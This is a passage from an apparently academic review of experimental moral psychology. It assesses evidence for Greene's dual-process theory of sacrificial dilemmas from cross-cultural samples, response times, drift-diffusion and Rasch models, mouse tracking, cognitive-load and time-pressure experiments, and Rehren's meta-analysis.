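A researcher who uses only one dilemma might report a cultural difference that reverses in another. In the trolley dilemma, for example, personal force mattered most in the Southern countries, but in the speedboat dilemma it mattered most in the Eastern countries (1.18 points, against 0.72 in the Southern ones). The estimates are imprecise enough that both differences could be due to chance.

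Bago and colleagues also tested Greene's claim that force and intention combine, so that force lowers approval more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. They calculated *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. In the trolley dilemma, the factor was more than 100 billion in the Western countries. It was 9.4 in the Southern countries, just short of the 10 that the researchers had required, and 0.6 in the Eastern countries, which favours neither possibility. When people who knew such dilemmas were included, the Southern evidence became strong but the Eastern evidence stayed weak. So the dislike of personal force seems very widespread, but its link with intention is well established only in some places.

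The study has an excellent sample of people, drawn from 45 countries, but it uses only two dilemmas. This imbalance is common in this research because recruiting another thousand participants is much easier than writing another good dilemma.

### How many people the sacrifice saves

The number of lives at stake is easy to vary without rewriting the story. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* reports that people became more willing to act as the number saved went up, by a similar amount in the trolley and footbridge problems. This is some evidence that people consider consequences when judging these cases, although many still refused to act.

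Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon asked whether the ratio of killed to saved also changes how much effort a utilitarian verdict takes. *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (2014) describes three experiments. In the first, participants judged a dilemma while remembering a pattern of dots, which they then had to reproduce. The pattern was simple or complex, to put a low or high *cognitive load* on working memory. When sacrificing one person would save five, people under high load approved less often than people under low load, as Greene's model predicts. When it would save 500, the load made no difference. The other two experiments used time pressure instead of dots and produced the same result.

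Trémolière and Bonnefon concluded that utilitarian verdicts can become effortless when the benefit is large enough. If so, a study may find an effect of cognitive load when its dilemmas involve saving five people and no effect when they involve saving hundreds, and both results may be correct for the dilemmas used.

Quinlan and Cohen describe a rival reading of the same results, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that under low load 60% of people approve whether five or 500 are saved, while under high load 45% approve when five are saved and 60% when 500 are. Distraction then reduces approval, but only when five are saved. The same figures also show that the number of lives saved affects people only when they are distracted. This second reading is hard to reconcile with Greene's model. If people need working memory to weigh up outcomes, distraction should make them less sensitive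 to the difference between five and 500, not more.

A defender of the model could answer that five lives are already enough for people with time to think, so more lives add nothing, while distracted people need a larger number to go against their first reaction. That is possible, but the model did not predict it. The critics go too far when they claim that load and time pressure increased approval, since the first experiment found a decrease at one ratio and no change at the other. That experiment also varied the ratio across only two critical dilemmas, so its results may depend on those particular dilemmas.

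### When the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one

In nearly all the dilemmas so far, the utilitarian answer is the one that strikes most people as wrong at first. As with the 2004 brain scans, any extra effort people make to reach that answer may come from its utilitarian content or just from going against a strong inclination. A set of dilemmas like Footbridge cannot separate these explanations, however large it is.

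In a 2012 brain-imaging study, Kahane, Katja Wiech and several colleagues tried to separate the effect of an answer's content from the effect of going against intuition. They added cases in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. For example, most people feel at once that they may tell a white lie to spare someone pain. A person who refuses because lying is wrong gives a deontological answer that most others find counterintuitive. If the effort comes from the utilitarian content of an answer, the people who would tell the lie should show signs of it, but if it comes from going against intuition, the people who refuse should.

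Participants found counterintuitive answers harder to give, whether the answers were utilitarian or deontological, and giving them was associated with more activity in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Most of the differences in brain activity depended on whether an answer was intuitive, and few on whether it was utilitarian. The researchers concluded that utilitarian and deontological verdicts do not come from distinct systems in the brain.

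Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene replied in 2014 that these deontological answers may not be counterintuitive for the people who give them. Someone who refuses to tell a white lie may simply have a strong immediate dislike of lying, and so have overridden no intuition. To test this, they used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how readily people question their first response. They reported that higher scorers gave more utilitarian verdicts in a standard sacrificial dilemma, but found no matching link between high scores and deontological answers in the white-lie cases.

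The reply identifies a real weakness in the 2012 study, which had to rely on what people in general find intuitive. But the lack of a correlation is weak evidence, because the test measures a general habit and can't show whether a particular person overrode a particular impulse. White lies also differ from Footbridge in more than intuitiveness, most obviously in that nobody dies. In Klenk's review, the intuitiveness of the utilitarian option has the largest effect of all (g = 2.12), but that figure comes from one study with 16 participants.

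Kahane has since kept to a fairly narrow claim. In his chapter *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014), he largely grants that deontological judgments rest on intuition and disputes only that utilitarian judgments are uniquely deliberative. Conway and Kahane return to the question in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, where Kahane argues that if the effort in utilitarian judgment goes into overcoming a strong feeling, a selfish person might need the same kind of effort to walk away from the victims of a train wreck. The paired cases would allow a more direct test than a scan or a puzzle score. If Kahane is right, distracting people should make them more willing to tell the white lie and less willing to push the man. On Greene's view, distraction should not make them more willing to tell the lie.

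### Hypothetical verdicts and real choices

Even a perfect set of dilemmas would only measure what people say about imaginary cases. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared an imaginary dilemma with one that participants believed was real. As Quinlan and Cohen describe it, each participant in the real condition stood in a laboratory before two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five would receive a painful but nonlethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the one. The machine was fake, and no mouse was harmed. Another group read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

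In the imaginary version, 34% of people let the five mice take the shock, compared with 16% in the real one. People were more utilitarian when they thought their choice had consequences. Their earlier answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

The missing correlation is a serious warning against treating dilemma scores as forecasts of behaviour, but it has a partial explanation. When 84% of people make the same choice, there is little variation for any score to predict, and one press of a button is a crude measure of moral outlook. The experiment also resembles Switch much more than Footbridge, since the participant diverts an existing threat by pressing a button. It therefore provides very little evidence about whether people who approve of the push in a hypothetical dilemma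 would actually push a stranger.

Bostyn's group thought that the people who pressed the button were showing a real concern for the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen object that the choice alone does not reveal the motive. A single decision process could produce both the hypothetical and the real results if the real situation made people readier to act, for instance because standing by while five animals suffer feels worse than reading about it. Conway defends research on dilemmas because they show how people resolve a conflict between an aversion to harm and a concern for outcomes, which also arises when staff at an overwhelmed hospital must decide whom to treat. He does not claim that dilemmas reveal anyone's principles.

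The simplest version of the dual-process theory does not easily explain the direction of the change. Live animals and a 20-second countdown should heighten emotion and leave less time for deliberation, both of which the theory associates with deontological choices, yet the participants chose the utilitarian option more often. Greene's account can allow for this if pressing a button provokes too little aversion to need overriding, but then the experiment does not support the theory either.

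## What response times can show

The 2001 response-time result depended on a few easy dilemmas, but later work has found the same raw pattern. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, for example, participants took an average of 6.6 seconds to approve of an act that did harm and 2.9 seconds to reject one. When the act only allowed harm to happen, the averages were 4.4 and 3.3 seconds. Many researchers would take such delays as a sign of deliberation.

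### From slow answers to deliberation

Researchers who infer deliberation from response times assume that it takes longer than intuition. On that assumption, if people are slower to give utilitarian verdicts than deontological ones, the utilitarian verdicts seem to come from deliberation. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that this is a reverse inference, like inferring emotion from brain activity, and that other things also affect how long people take.

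Greene's model may not predict slow approval. Quinlan and Cohen point out that if two independent processes run at once and the first to finish determines the answer, the fast emotional process will nearly always finish first and will never slow the other one down. Emotion can interfere with reasoning only if people wait for both processes to finish, and in that case rejections should be slow too. The corrective model does predict slow approval, because it implies that people either give the emotional answer at once or spend time overriding it. Response times therefore mainly test the corrective model.

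The rival explanation is that response times reflect how evenly balanced the options are. People take longer to choose between two holidays they like equally than between a holiday and a week of dental work. Most people lean against pushing the man off the bridge, so many of those who approve of it will have found it a close call, while many of those who reject it will have found the choice easy. Approval would then be slower on average even if everyone reached their verdict in the same way.

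### Evidence that builds up to a decision

Psychologists often make this explanation precise with the *drift-diffusion model*, which they have long used for quick choices between two options. In this model, a person gathers evidence bit by bit until the running total reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. "Evidence" here means anything that inclines the person towards an answer, including a feeling of horror. Each bit is noisy, so the total fluctuates and sometimes reaches the bound for the answer that the evidence as a whole does not favour.

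Two quantities matter most. The *drift rate*, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of one answer. The distance between the bounds, a, represents caution, since a cautious person waits for more evidence before answering. If the noise is set to 1 and the person starts halfway between the bounds, then the probability P of giving the favoured answer and the average time taken to decide are:

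P = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. The time covers only the decision, not the reading or the key press.

With a = 2, a dilemma with a drift rate of 2 takes 0.48 seconds on average, and 98% of answers are the favoured one. As the drift rate falls towards 0, the answers approach an even split and the average time rises to its maximum of 1 second. For any given dilemma, the two answers take the same time on average.

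The answers can still differ in response time when a researcher averages over several dilemmas. Suppose 100 people judge two dilemmas. Both incline them towards rejecting the harm, one strongly (v = 1) and the other weakly (v = 0.2).

| Dilemma | Reject | Approve | Average time to reject | Average time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided (v = 1) | 88 | 12 | 0.76 seconds | 0.76 seconds |
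| Close (v = 0.2) | 60 | 40 | 0.99 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Both together | 148 | 52 | 0.85 seconds | 0.94 seconds |

Approval seems to take about 10% longer than rejection, even though a single process produces both answers. This is because most approvals come from the close dilemma, which everyone answers slowly. If both dilemmas inclined people towards approval instead, rejection would be slower by the same calculation. The gap also grows as the dilemmas become more unequal. With drift rates of 3 and 0, the less common answer takes 1.00 seconds on average and the more common one takes 0.55 seconds.

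Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, found a change of this kind in real data when 91 students judged dilemmas from the sets that Greene and Koenigs had used. Approving a personal harm took 4.22 seconds on average and rejecting one took 3.60. Koop then kept only the dilemmas in which more than 5% of people had approved the harm. In the personal dilemmas that remained, 52% of answers were approvals, and the averages were 4.21 seconds for approving and 4.17 for rejecting.

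The same reasoning may explain why rejections of impersonal harms were the slowest answers in Moore, Clark and Kane's 2008 study with matched scenarios. Quinlan and Cohen see no obvious explanation for this in dual-process theory, but these rejections may have been rare. When Koop used slightly edited versions of the same scenarios, only 23% of the answers to the impersonal ones were rejections.

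*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012) classified dilemmas by how many deontological principles the proposed act violated, such as the principle against using personal force to cause intended harm. Cummins and Cummins took the dual-process model to predict that people would decide more slowly when an act violated more principles, but people decided those dilemmas faster. That makes sense if each further violation makes the case more one-sided.

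The basic model wrongly implies that the two answers to the same question have identical response times (Heathcote and Matzke, 2022). Researchers correct this by letting quantities such as the drift rate vary from one occasion to the next. A rare answer then tends to come from occasions when the evidence happened to be weak, so it is slow for the same reason as the approvals in the table. Even a comparison within one dilemma can therefore mislead if one answer is much rarer than the other.

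### Comparing people at their own balance point

A fair comparison therefore needs cases in which the two answers are equally likely. These are hard to find by choosing dilemmas alone, because a dilemma that is close for one person may be easy for another. Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, solved this problem with a method from educational testing. The Rasch model estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Baron's group treated utilitarian verdicts as if they were the right answers, purely for the sake of the calculation. A person's "ability", A, is their general tendency to give utilitarian verdicts, and a dilemma's "difficulty", D, is its tendency to elicit deontological ones:

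probability of a utilitarian verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)))

Someone with A = 1 has an even chance of approving a sacrifice with D = 1, but only a 12% chance with D = 3. The formula has the same form as the one for P in the drift-diffusion model, with A − D in place of va. If response time depends on how close A and D are, people should be slowest when the two are equal, whichever answer they give.

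Baron and colleagues found this pattern in five datasets that three of the researchers had collected for other purposes. People took longest over dilemmas where their own inclinations were divided. For people with a weak utilitarian tendency, these were the dilemmas where others most readily approved of the action, while people with a strong tendency were slowest where most others rejected it.

The corrective model makes a different prediction for the point where A equals D. If some people who give utilitarian verdicts there first leaned towards rejection and then changed their minds, utilitarian verdicts should still be slower on average. Rarity can't explain such a delay, because both verdicts are equally common there. The 2012 data showed no delay. Baron and Gürçay then combined 26 data sets in *A meta-analysis of response-time tests* (2017) and again found no overall difference in time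 between the two verdicts at that point. This held for all three kinds of moral question in the data.

A calculation with the drift-diffusion model shows why the comparison is informative. Suppose that people begin with a lean towards rejection, starting 0.5 from the bound for rejecting and 1.5 from the bound for approving. The two answers are then equally likely only if the evidence favours approval, with a drift rate of about 0.61. Approvals would take 1.13 seconds on average and rejections 0.51. An initial lean of that size would be hard to miss in 26 data sets. Finding one would not have proved that people overcame it by deliberating, since the calculation still assumes a single process.

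The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the corrective model as a general account of utilitarian verdicts. It doesn't rule out that an aversion to harm and a concern for numbers compete from the start, or that a minority of people correct themselves. The Rasch model assigns each person one overall tendency, A, regardless of its cause, so a callous person who approves at once and a conscientious one who approves after a struggle could have the same A. Their average response time might match that of the people who reject the harm.

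Surprisingly, the meta-analysis also found that people with a stronger utilitarian tendency took longer overall. They may have been more reflective, as Greene's model would suggest, or just more cautious about answering any question. Baron and Gürçay showed that a drift-diffusion model could reproduce the main features of this effect too.

### Following the mouse

A response time is a single number, so it can't show whether someone leaned towards one answer before giving the other. Koop tried to observe this directly by tracking mouse movements. Participants read a dilemma and clicked a box at the bottom of the screen, and two answers then appeared in the upper corners. The computer recorded the position of the mouse 100 times a second as they moved it to their choice. In other experiments, people who changed their minds during a choice had started towards one option and then turned towards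 the other.

According to the corrective model, someone who approves of a personal harm should start moving the cursor towards "no" and then swerve to "yes", while someone who rejects it should move fairly directly to "no". Koop measured how far each path curved away from a straight line, how often it changed direction and how often it crossed the middle of the screen.

The first experiment showed no sign of the predicted swerve. In personal dilemmas, the mouse crossed the middle an average of 0.94 times when people approved of the harm and 1.03 times when they rejected it, a difference well within chance. The method was probably sensitive enough for moral dilemmas, because when Koop grouped the dilemmas by how difficult participants had found them, the difficult ones produced more curved paths and more crossings.

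The second experiment was better able to detect the pattern the corrective model predicts. Another 96 students judged matched scenarios on a larger screen and chose between two described actions instead of "yes" and "no". This time the paths did differ, but in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. In personal dilemmas, people crossed the middle 1.57 times on average when they gave a deontological answer and 1.31 times when they gave a utilitarian one. Koop warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because it largely disappeared without a few dilemmas that nearly everyone answered in the utilitarian way.

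People may have felt the pull against the harm, and overcome it, while they were still reading. Koop hid the proposed action until the click in the first experiment but concedes that participants could sometimes guess it. In the second, the text had already described the act and its victim. Koop replies that personal dilemmas took longer than impersonal ones only after the mouse had begun to move, so people were still deciding then. That shows that they made part of the decision while moving the mouse, though their first reaction could have come earlier. The mouse data therefore add some support to the meta-analysis but would be weak evidence alone.

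### The same dispute about cooperation

Researchers who study cooperation have had a similar debate. In a *public goods game*, each member of a group receives money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. In 2012, David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly put in more. They took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness is calculated, and then ran experiments that varied how people decided.

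Krajbich and colleagues illustrate the problem with drinks. Two researchers want to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. One happens to offer excellent ales and poor bourbons, so her participants choose ale quickly and bourbon slowly. The other does the reverse and finds that people choose bourbon faster. Neither can conclude that one drink is the intuitive choice, because their results depend on the quality of the drinks they offered.

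Krajbich and colleagues then produced the same effect deliberately. In an existing experiment, 41 people had chosen between $25 now and a larger sum later. They chose the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two kinds of choice took about equally long. The researchers removed the 76 of the 216 questions in which waiting was most attractive by the standards of an earlier study. In the remaining questions, people chose the immediate money 68% of the time, and these choices were significantly faster than choices to wait (1.15 seconds against 1.26). A researcher who had asked only those questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

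Next they repeated the public goods game with 175 people in Zurich. Each person had 40 units of money and made three decisions, which differed only in how much every member of the group would receive for each unit contributed. Contributing costs the giver little and helps the others a lot when that return is 0.9 units, but it costs a lot and helps little when the return is 0.3. The 2012 experiment had used 0.5. The table compares the faster and slower halves of the participants.

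| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave more than the slower half only when contributing was attractive, and significantly less when it was unattractive. The difference in the middle condition could be due to chance. This is evidence against the view that cooperation is simply the fast, intuitive response, since the faster half should then have given more every time. The experiment is convincing because the researchers predicted the reversal and produced it by changing one number.

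Rand reached a similar conclusion in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015), which reports seven studies of games in which helping others is costly. In the first three, people who gave intermediate amounts took longer than people who gave very little or very much. Two more studies traced differences in speed to how torn people were between selfish and cooperative motives. In the last two, encouraging participants to rely on intuition rather than reflection increased cooperation, but it did not make them feel less conflicted or choose more extreme amounts. Conflict and reflection therefore seem to be different things, and conflict explains how long people take when they set their own pace.

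Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, explain why some studies found quick cooperation and others quick selfishness. People decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so where most people strongly want to cooperate, most of the fast decisions will be cooperative. They cite a comparison in which cooperation was faster, relative to defection, among Americans than among people in India, where cooperation between strangers is less common. They still think that intuition favours cooperation, but they base this on experiments that impose a time limit, not on how fast people decide when they have no limit.

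Fast decisions might also look generous because people who decide quickly make more mistakes, as Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) caution in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*. Someone who means to keep all their money can only err by giving some away, so any mistake will look like generosity. Sacrificial dilemmas have no agreed right answer, but careless reading could have a similar effect there, since random answers would push approval of an unpopular act up towards 50%.

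### What response times can establish with a model

Response times remain useful if researchers vary the conflict between options instead of labelling one answer as intuitive. The commentary *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) defends this use with puzzles about probability. In one, Paul comes from a group in which nearly everyone is a nurse, but his description suggests a doctor. Most people answer "doctor". In an experiment by Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic, people took about five seconds longer to give the stereotyped answer when it conflicted with the proportions in the group than when it matched them. So people seem to notice the conflict even when they follow the stereotype.

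Pennycook and colleagues accept that a drift-diffusion model can explain this delay, because the contradiction makes the two answers more evenly matched. They think the model has more trouble explaining a second finding. Making the numbers more extreme, 995 to 5 instead of 700 to 300, slowed people who followed the stereotype but not people who followed the numbers. In the basic model, a change in the evidence should affect the times for both answers. They explain the result by proposing that people who follow the numbers spend most of their time setting the stereotype aside, and the stereotype is the same in both versions. A more flexible accumulation model might also fit, but a change that slows only one answer is far better evidence for two processes than a simple difference in speed.

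Fitting a model to the answers and times together can also separate causes that an average would combine. *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* lists the quantities that researchers estimate: how fast evidence builds up, how cautious the person is, any starting bias and the time spent on things other than deciding. If the corrective model is right, people should start with a bias towards rejection, or the evidence should favour rejection at first and approval later. In the second case, quick answers would be mostly rejections and slow ones mostly approvals, even if people were evenly divided overall.

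But a good fit does not show what the evidence consists of. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that the same drift-diffusion model best described both moral choices and choices about what people saw, although the brain activity differed. Unlike the choice in Footbridge, those moral choices had answers that the researchers could score as correct. The accumulating total could also combine a quick feeling with a slower calculation, and Carlos Alós-Ferrer published a drift-diffusion model with two processes in 2016. The method also works best with many fast decisions from each person, whereas people usually judge a given dilemma once and take several seconds to do so.

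The model is especially helpful for interpreting experiments that hurry people, because a deadline may make them less cautious without changing how they think. If 73% of people approve of a sacrifice when the bounds are 2 apart (v = 0.5), a deadline that reduces the distance to 1 lowers approval to 62%. This looks like the drop that Greene's model predicts when people deliberate less. But if only 27% approve of a sacrifice at first, the same change raises approval to 38%. If deliberation produces utilitarian verdicts, hurrying people should reduce approval in both cases.

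## Rushing, distracting and slowing people down

Response times are hard to interpret partly because people decide for themselves how long to think. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups and varying how much each group can deliberate. If Greene's model is right, rushing or distracting people should lower their approval of sacrifices, and slowing them down should raise it.

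### Five methods and how they can fail

| Method | What participants do | Why it should affect deliberation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Answer before a deadline | Deliberation is slow | They misread the story, or have enough time anyway |
| Time delay | Wait before they may answer | They have time to reconsider | They decide at once and wait idly |
| Cognitive load | Remember a pattern of dots, or watch for a certain digit, while judging | The second task occupies working memory | They neglect the second task, or just take longer |
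| Depletion | Do something tiring or stressful first | Tired people are less able or willing to make an effort | They recover, or the stress changes their feelings |
| Induction | Follow an instruction to trust their intuition or to reflect, or do a task that encourages reflection | They approach the dilemma differently | They ignore it, or give the answer they think the researcher wants |

A deadline can keep people from understanding the story as well as from deliberating, and people who haven't understood it may guess. Guessing, like answering less cautiously, lowers approval of a sacrifice that most people approve of and raises approval of one that most people reject. Some researchers avoid this by letting people read the story first and timing only the answer, but then people can start deliberating while they read.

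Someone told to think logically may conclude that the researcher wants a calculated answer, and supply one. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. A subtler way to encourage reflection is to begin with the Cognitive Reflection Test, where people learn to question their first response because the questions have tempting wrong answers. In 2012, Joseph Paxton and colleagues reported that people who took the test first gave more utilitarian verdicts.

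Depletion, or tiring people out, is the hardest method to interpret. Researchers have kept people awake, made them cycle hard or put them through a stressful test. Each of these may change people's emotions as well as their capacity for effort, so a drop in utilitarian verdicts could support Greene's claim about emotion without showing anything about deliberation. Psychologists also dispute whether a demanding task reduces people's self-control afterwards.

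A *manipulation check* is a separate measurement of whether the method worked. The most common kind compares response times, because people who are deliberating should be slower. This is weak evidence, because people may obey an instruction to take their time without reasoning any further. Of the 109 effects in Rehren's meta-analysis, 51 came from studies that reported no check.

### The experiments that made the case

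The best-known load experiment is by Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. They gave 82 people high-conflict personal dilemmas such as the crying baby. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared in a stream of digits below the text.

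The digit task delayed utilitarian verdicts by about 0.75 seconds on average and had no detectable effect on the speed of deontological ones. But people approved of the sacrifices just as often with the task as without it. Greene's group had predicted slower utilitarian verdicts, fewer of them, or both, so they counted the result as support for their theory. The delay suggests that the task and utilitarian verdicts use some of the same mental resources, but the experiment provides no evidence that deliberation changes what people decide.

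Greene's group speculated that participants "were determined to push through" the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to give a utilitarian verdict. That objection is too strong, since someone could resolve to finish comparing the outcomes without knowing which verdict they would reach. But some people who finished the comparison would presumably still have rejected the sacrifice, and the distraction should have slowed them too. The explanation therefore works only if most people who rejected the sacrifice hardly compared the outcomes.

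The article also suggests a simpler reason for the delay. A stream of digits might make people lose track of the numbers of lives, so that anyone who relied on those numbers had to check them again. Researchers can test this with a second task that doesn't use numbers. Trémolière and Bonnefon's patterns of dots lowered approval when the sacrifice would save five people, so a distraction can affect verdicts without involving numbers.

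Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, were the first to report that changing the time available changed the verdicts themselves. They gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas that had divided opinion fairly evenly in a pilot study. After reading each story, one group had at most eight seconds to answer and the other had to wait three minutes. In a second experiment, 80 students answered at their own pace. The researchers told half of them to answer quickly and intuitively, and half to deliberate for as long as they liked.

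The table shows the share of answers that rejected the proposed act. Suter and Hertwig called a personal dilemma high-conflict if the harm was a means of saving the others and low-conflict if it was a side effect.

| Dilemmas | Eight-second limit | Three-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three high-conflict personal | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Two low-conflict personal | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
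| Five impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant. Greene's model predicts this pattern, which appeared with two different methods. But the effect comes entirely from three stories that both experiments used (the submarine, the crying baby and the lifeboat), so an oddity in one of them could have produced the same result twice.

It's also unclear what the deadline changed. Participants had already spent about 27 seconds reading each story, and those with the eight-second limit answered in less than three seconds. They had time to spare, so the countdown may have affected them by creating a sense of urgency.

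A more serious doubt comes from another group of 34 students, who spent three minutes on a distracting task before giving an intuitive answer. They rejected 31% of the high-conflict sacrifices, the same share as the students who had spent three minutes deliberating. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control a first reaction. The initial aversion may also simply fade after a few minutes. On either explanation, the more utilitarian verdicts did not require conscious, effortful reasoning, and a delay can change verdicts even if people spend it thinking about something else.

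### A larger test in three countries

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged four dilemmas: Switch, Footbridge, Fumes and Lifeboat. In Fumes, a hospital watchman can divert poisonous fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. In Lifeboat, someone can keep an overloaded boat afloat by throwing an injured passenger overboard.

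In the main experiment, 543 people had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and 559 had to wait at least that long before answering. In a smaller experiment with 311 Swedish students, half of the groups did a distracting or tiring task. The table shows how many people approved of each sacrifice.

| Dilemma | Deadline | Delay | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
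| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim could survive | not used | not used | 23% | 18% |
| All dilemmas | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Hurried people gave slightly more utilitarian verdicts overall than people who had to wait, and distracted people gave slightly fewer. Either difference could be due to chance. In Footbridge, the dilemma Greene's model was designed to explain, a deadline should have reduced approval of the push. Instead, approval rose from 15% to 25%, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Judging from the percentages, about 20 of the hurried participants missed the deadline. Even if all of them had rejected the push, approval would still have been 24%.

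Guessing or reduced caution could explain this result, but neither can explain the result for Switch, where the deadline moved approval further from 50%. The safest conclusion is that the deadline affected the dilemmas differently, and that researchers who used only Footbridge would have reported the opposite result from researchers who used only Lifeboat.

The wording of the Lifeboat dilemma mattered far more than any of the methods. Tinghög's group noticed that the injured passenger was the only victim in the set of dilemmas who would die anyway, and removed this detail partway through the load experiment. Approval then dropped from about 70% to about 20%. The two versions went to different groups of students at different times, so this was not a randomised comparison, but the drop is several times larger than any effect of load or time in the study.

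A weakness of the timing experiment is that the 35 seconds apparently had to cover reading as well as deciding. Suter and Hertwig's students needed about 27 seconds to read similar stories. Hurried participants may have skimmed the text. Those in the other group may have had only a few seconds left to wait after reading, and nothing made them use that time to think.

The manipulation check was done in a separate session, where people chose between a bowl in which 9 of 100 jellybeans would win a prize and a bowl in which 1 of 10 would. The larger bowl has more winning beans but worse odds. When people had to choose within seven seconds, 34% picked it, compared with 18% of those who had to wait 20 seconds. This shows that a seven-second limit can make people more impulsive about a short question, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a 35-second limit on a long one.

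Quinlan and Cohen are only partly right to argue that the study was too large for low statistical power to explain why it found no effect. The timing experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, and the load experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32. Together they count against effects as large as those in Basel, but a much smaller effect could still exist.

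### Pooling the experiments

Most experiments in this field are too small to detect such an effect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference of g between two groups of equal size, a researcher needs about this many people in each group:

n = 15.7 / g²

Rehren's studies had about 200 participants on average. With 100 people in each group, a researcher can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. If the true effect is 0.1, most studies of this size will miss it, and those that reach statistical significance in the expected direction will greatly exaggerate it.

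A meta-analysis can overcome this problem by combining the studies. Rehren searched for experiments in which adults judged whether a sacrifice was right or acceptable, and left out those that asked what participants themselves would do. He found usable data from 68 studies in 44 articles, with 14,003 participants in total. He omitted four other studies because he could not obtain the necessary figures, but none of them had reported a significant effect.

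The pooled effect of 0.06 (interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057) was in the direction Greene's model predicts but narrowly missed statistical significance. The individual effects varied much more than chance would explain. Rehren attributed 81% of the total variation to real differences among effects within the same studies and 2% to differences between studies. This would make sense if the effect of deliberation depended on the dilemma, as it seemed to in the experiment by Tinghög's group.

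Even 0.06 may be too high. Rehren found hardly any small published studies with results that went against the model. By chance, the results of small studies should fall well above and well below the true effect, so some unfavourable results were probably never published. He used two methods to correct for this.

The *trim-and-fill* method adds imaginary studies to mirror the lopsided ones until the results are symmetrical. It added 17 and gave an estimate of −0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.05). The other method, *PET-PEESE*, uses the relationship between a study's effect and its standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. In its simplest form, it fits a straight line:

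effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Here b₀ is the effect expected from a study so large that its standard error is zero. If studies with a standard error of 0.3 found an average effect of 0.3, and those with a standard error of 0.1 found 0.1, the line would give an effect of zero at a standard error of zero, which would suggest no real effect. For Rehren's data, the corrected estimate was −0.11 (interval −0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that deliberation makes people slightly less utilitarian. But this method tends to overcorrect, and Rehren interprets the result as a sign of no effect rather than a reversed one.

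The unpublished work in his sample is consistent with this pattern. For example, Houston's (2010) Harvard master's thesis, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere*, reported four online experiments with a total of 686 participants. Neither cognitive load nor time pressure interfered with utilitarian verdicts.

Rehren also calculated separate estimates for particular kinds of study and sample.

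| Effects included | Pooled g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Students | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European samples | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Successful manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Two or more methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Peer-reviewed | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
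| Not peer-reviewed | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

The estimates for students, European samples and studies with successful checks are the most favourable to Greene. But nobody predicted that students or Europeans would respond more strongly, and with so many subgroups, some are likely to stand out by chance. Students in a supervised laboratory may also follow instructions more carefully than people online, which would make the methods more effective. Small laboratory studies may also be especially prone to publication bias. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

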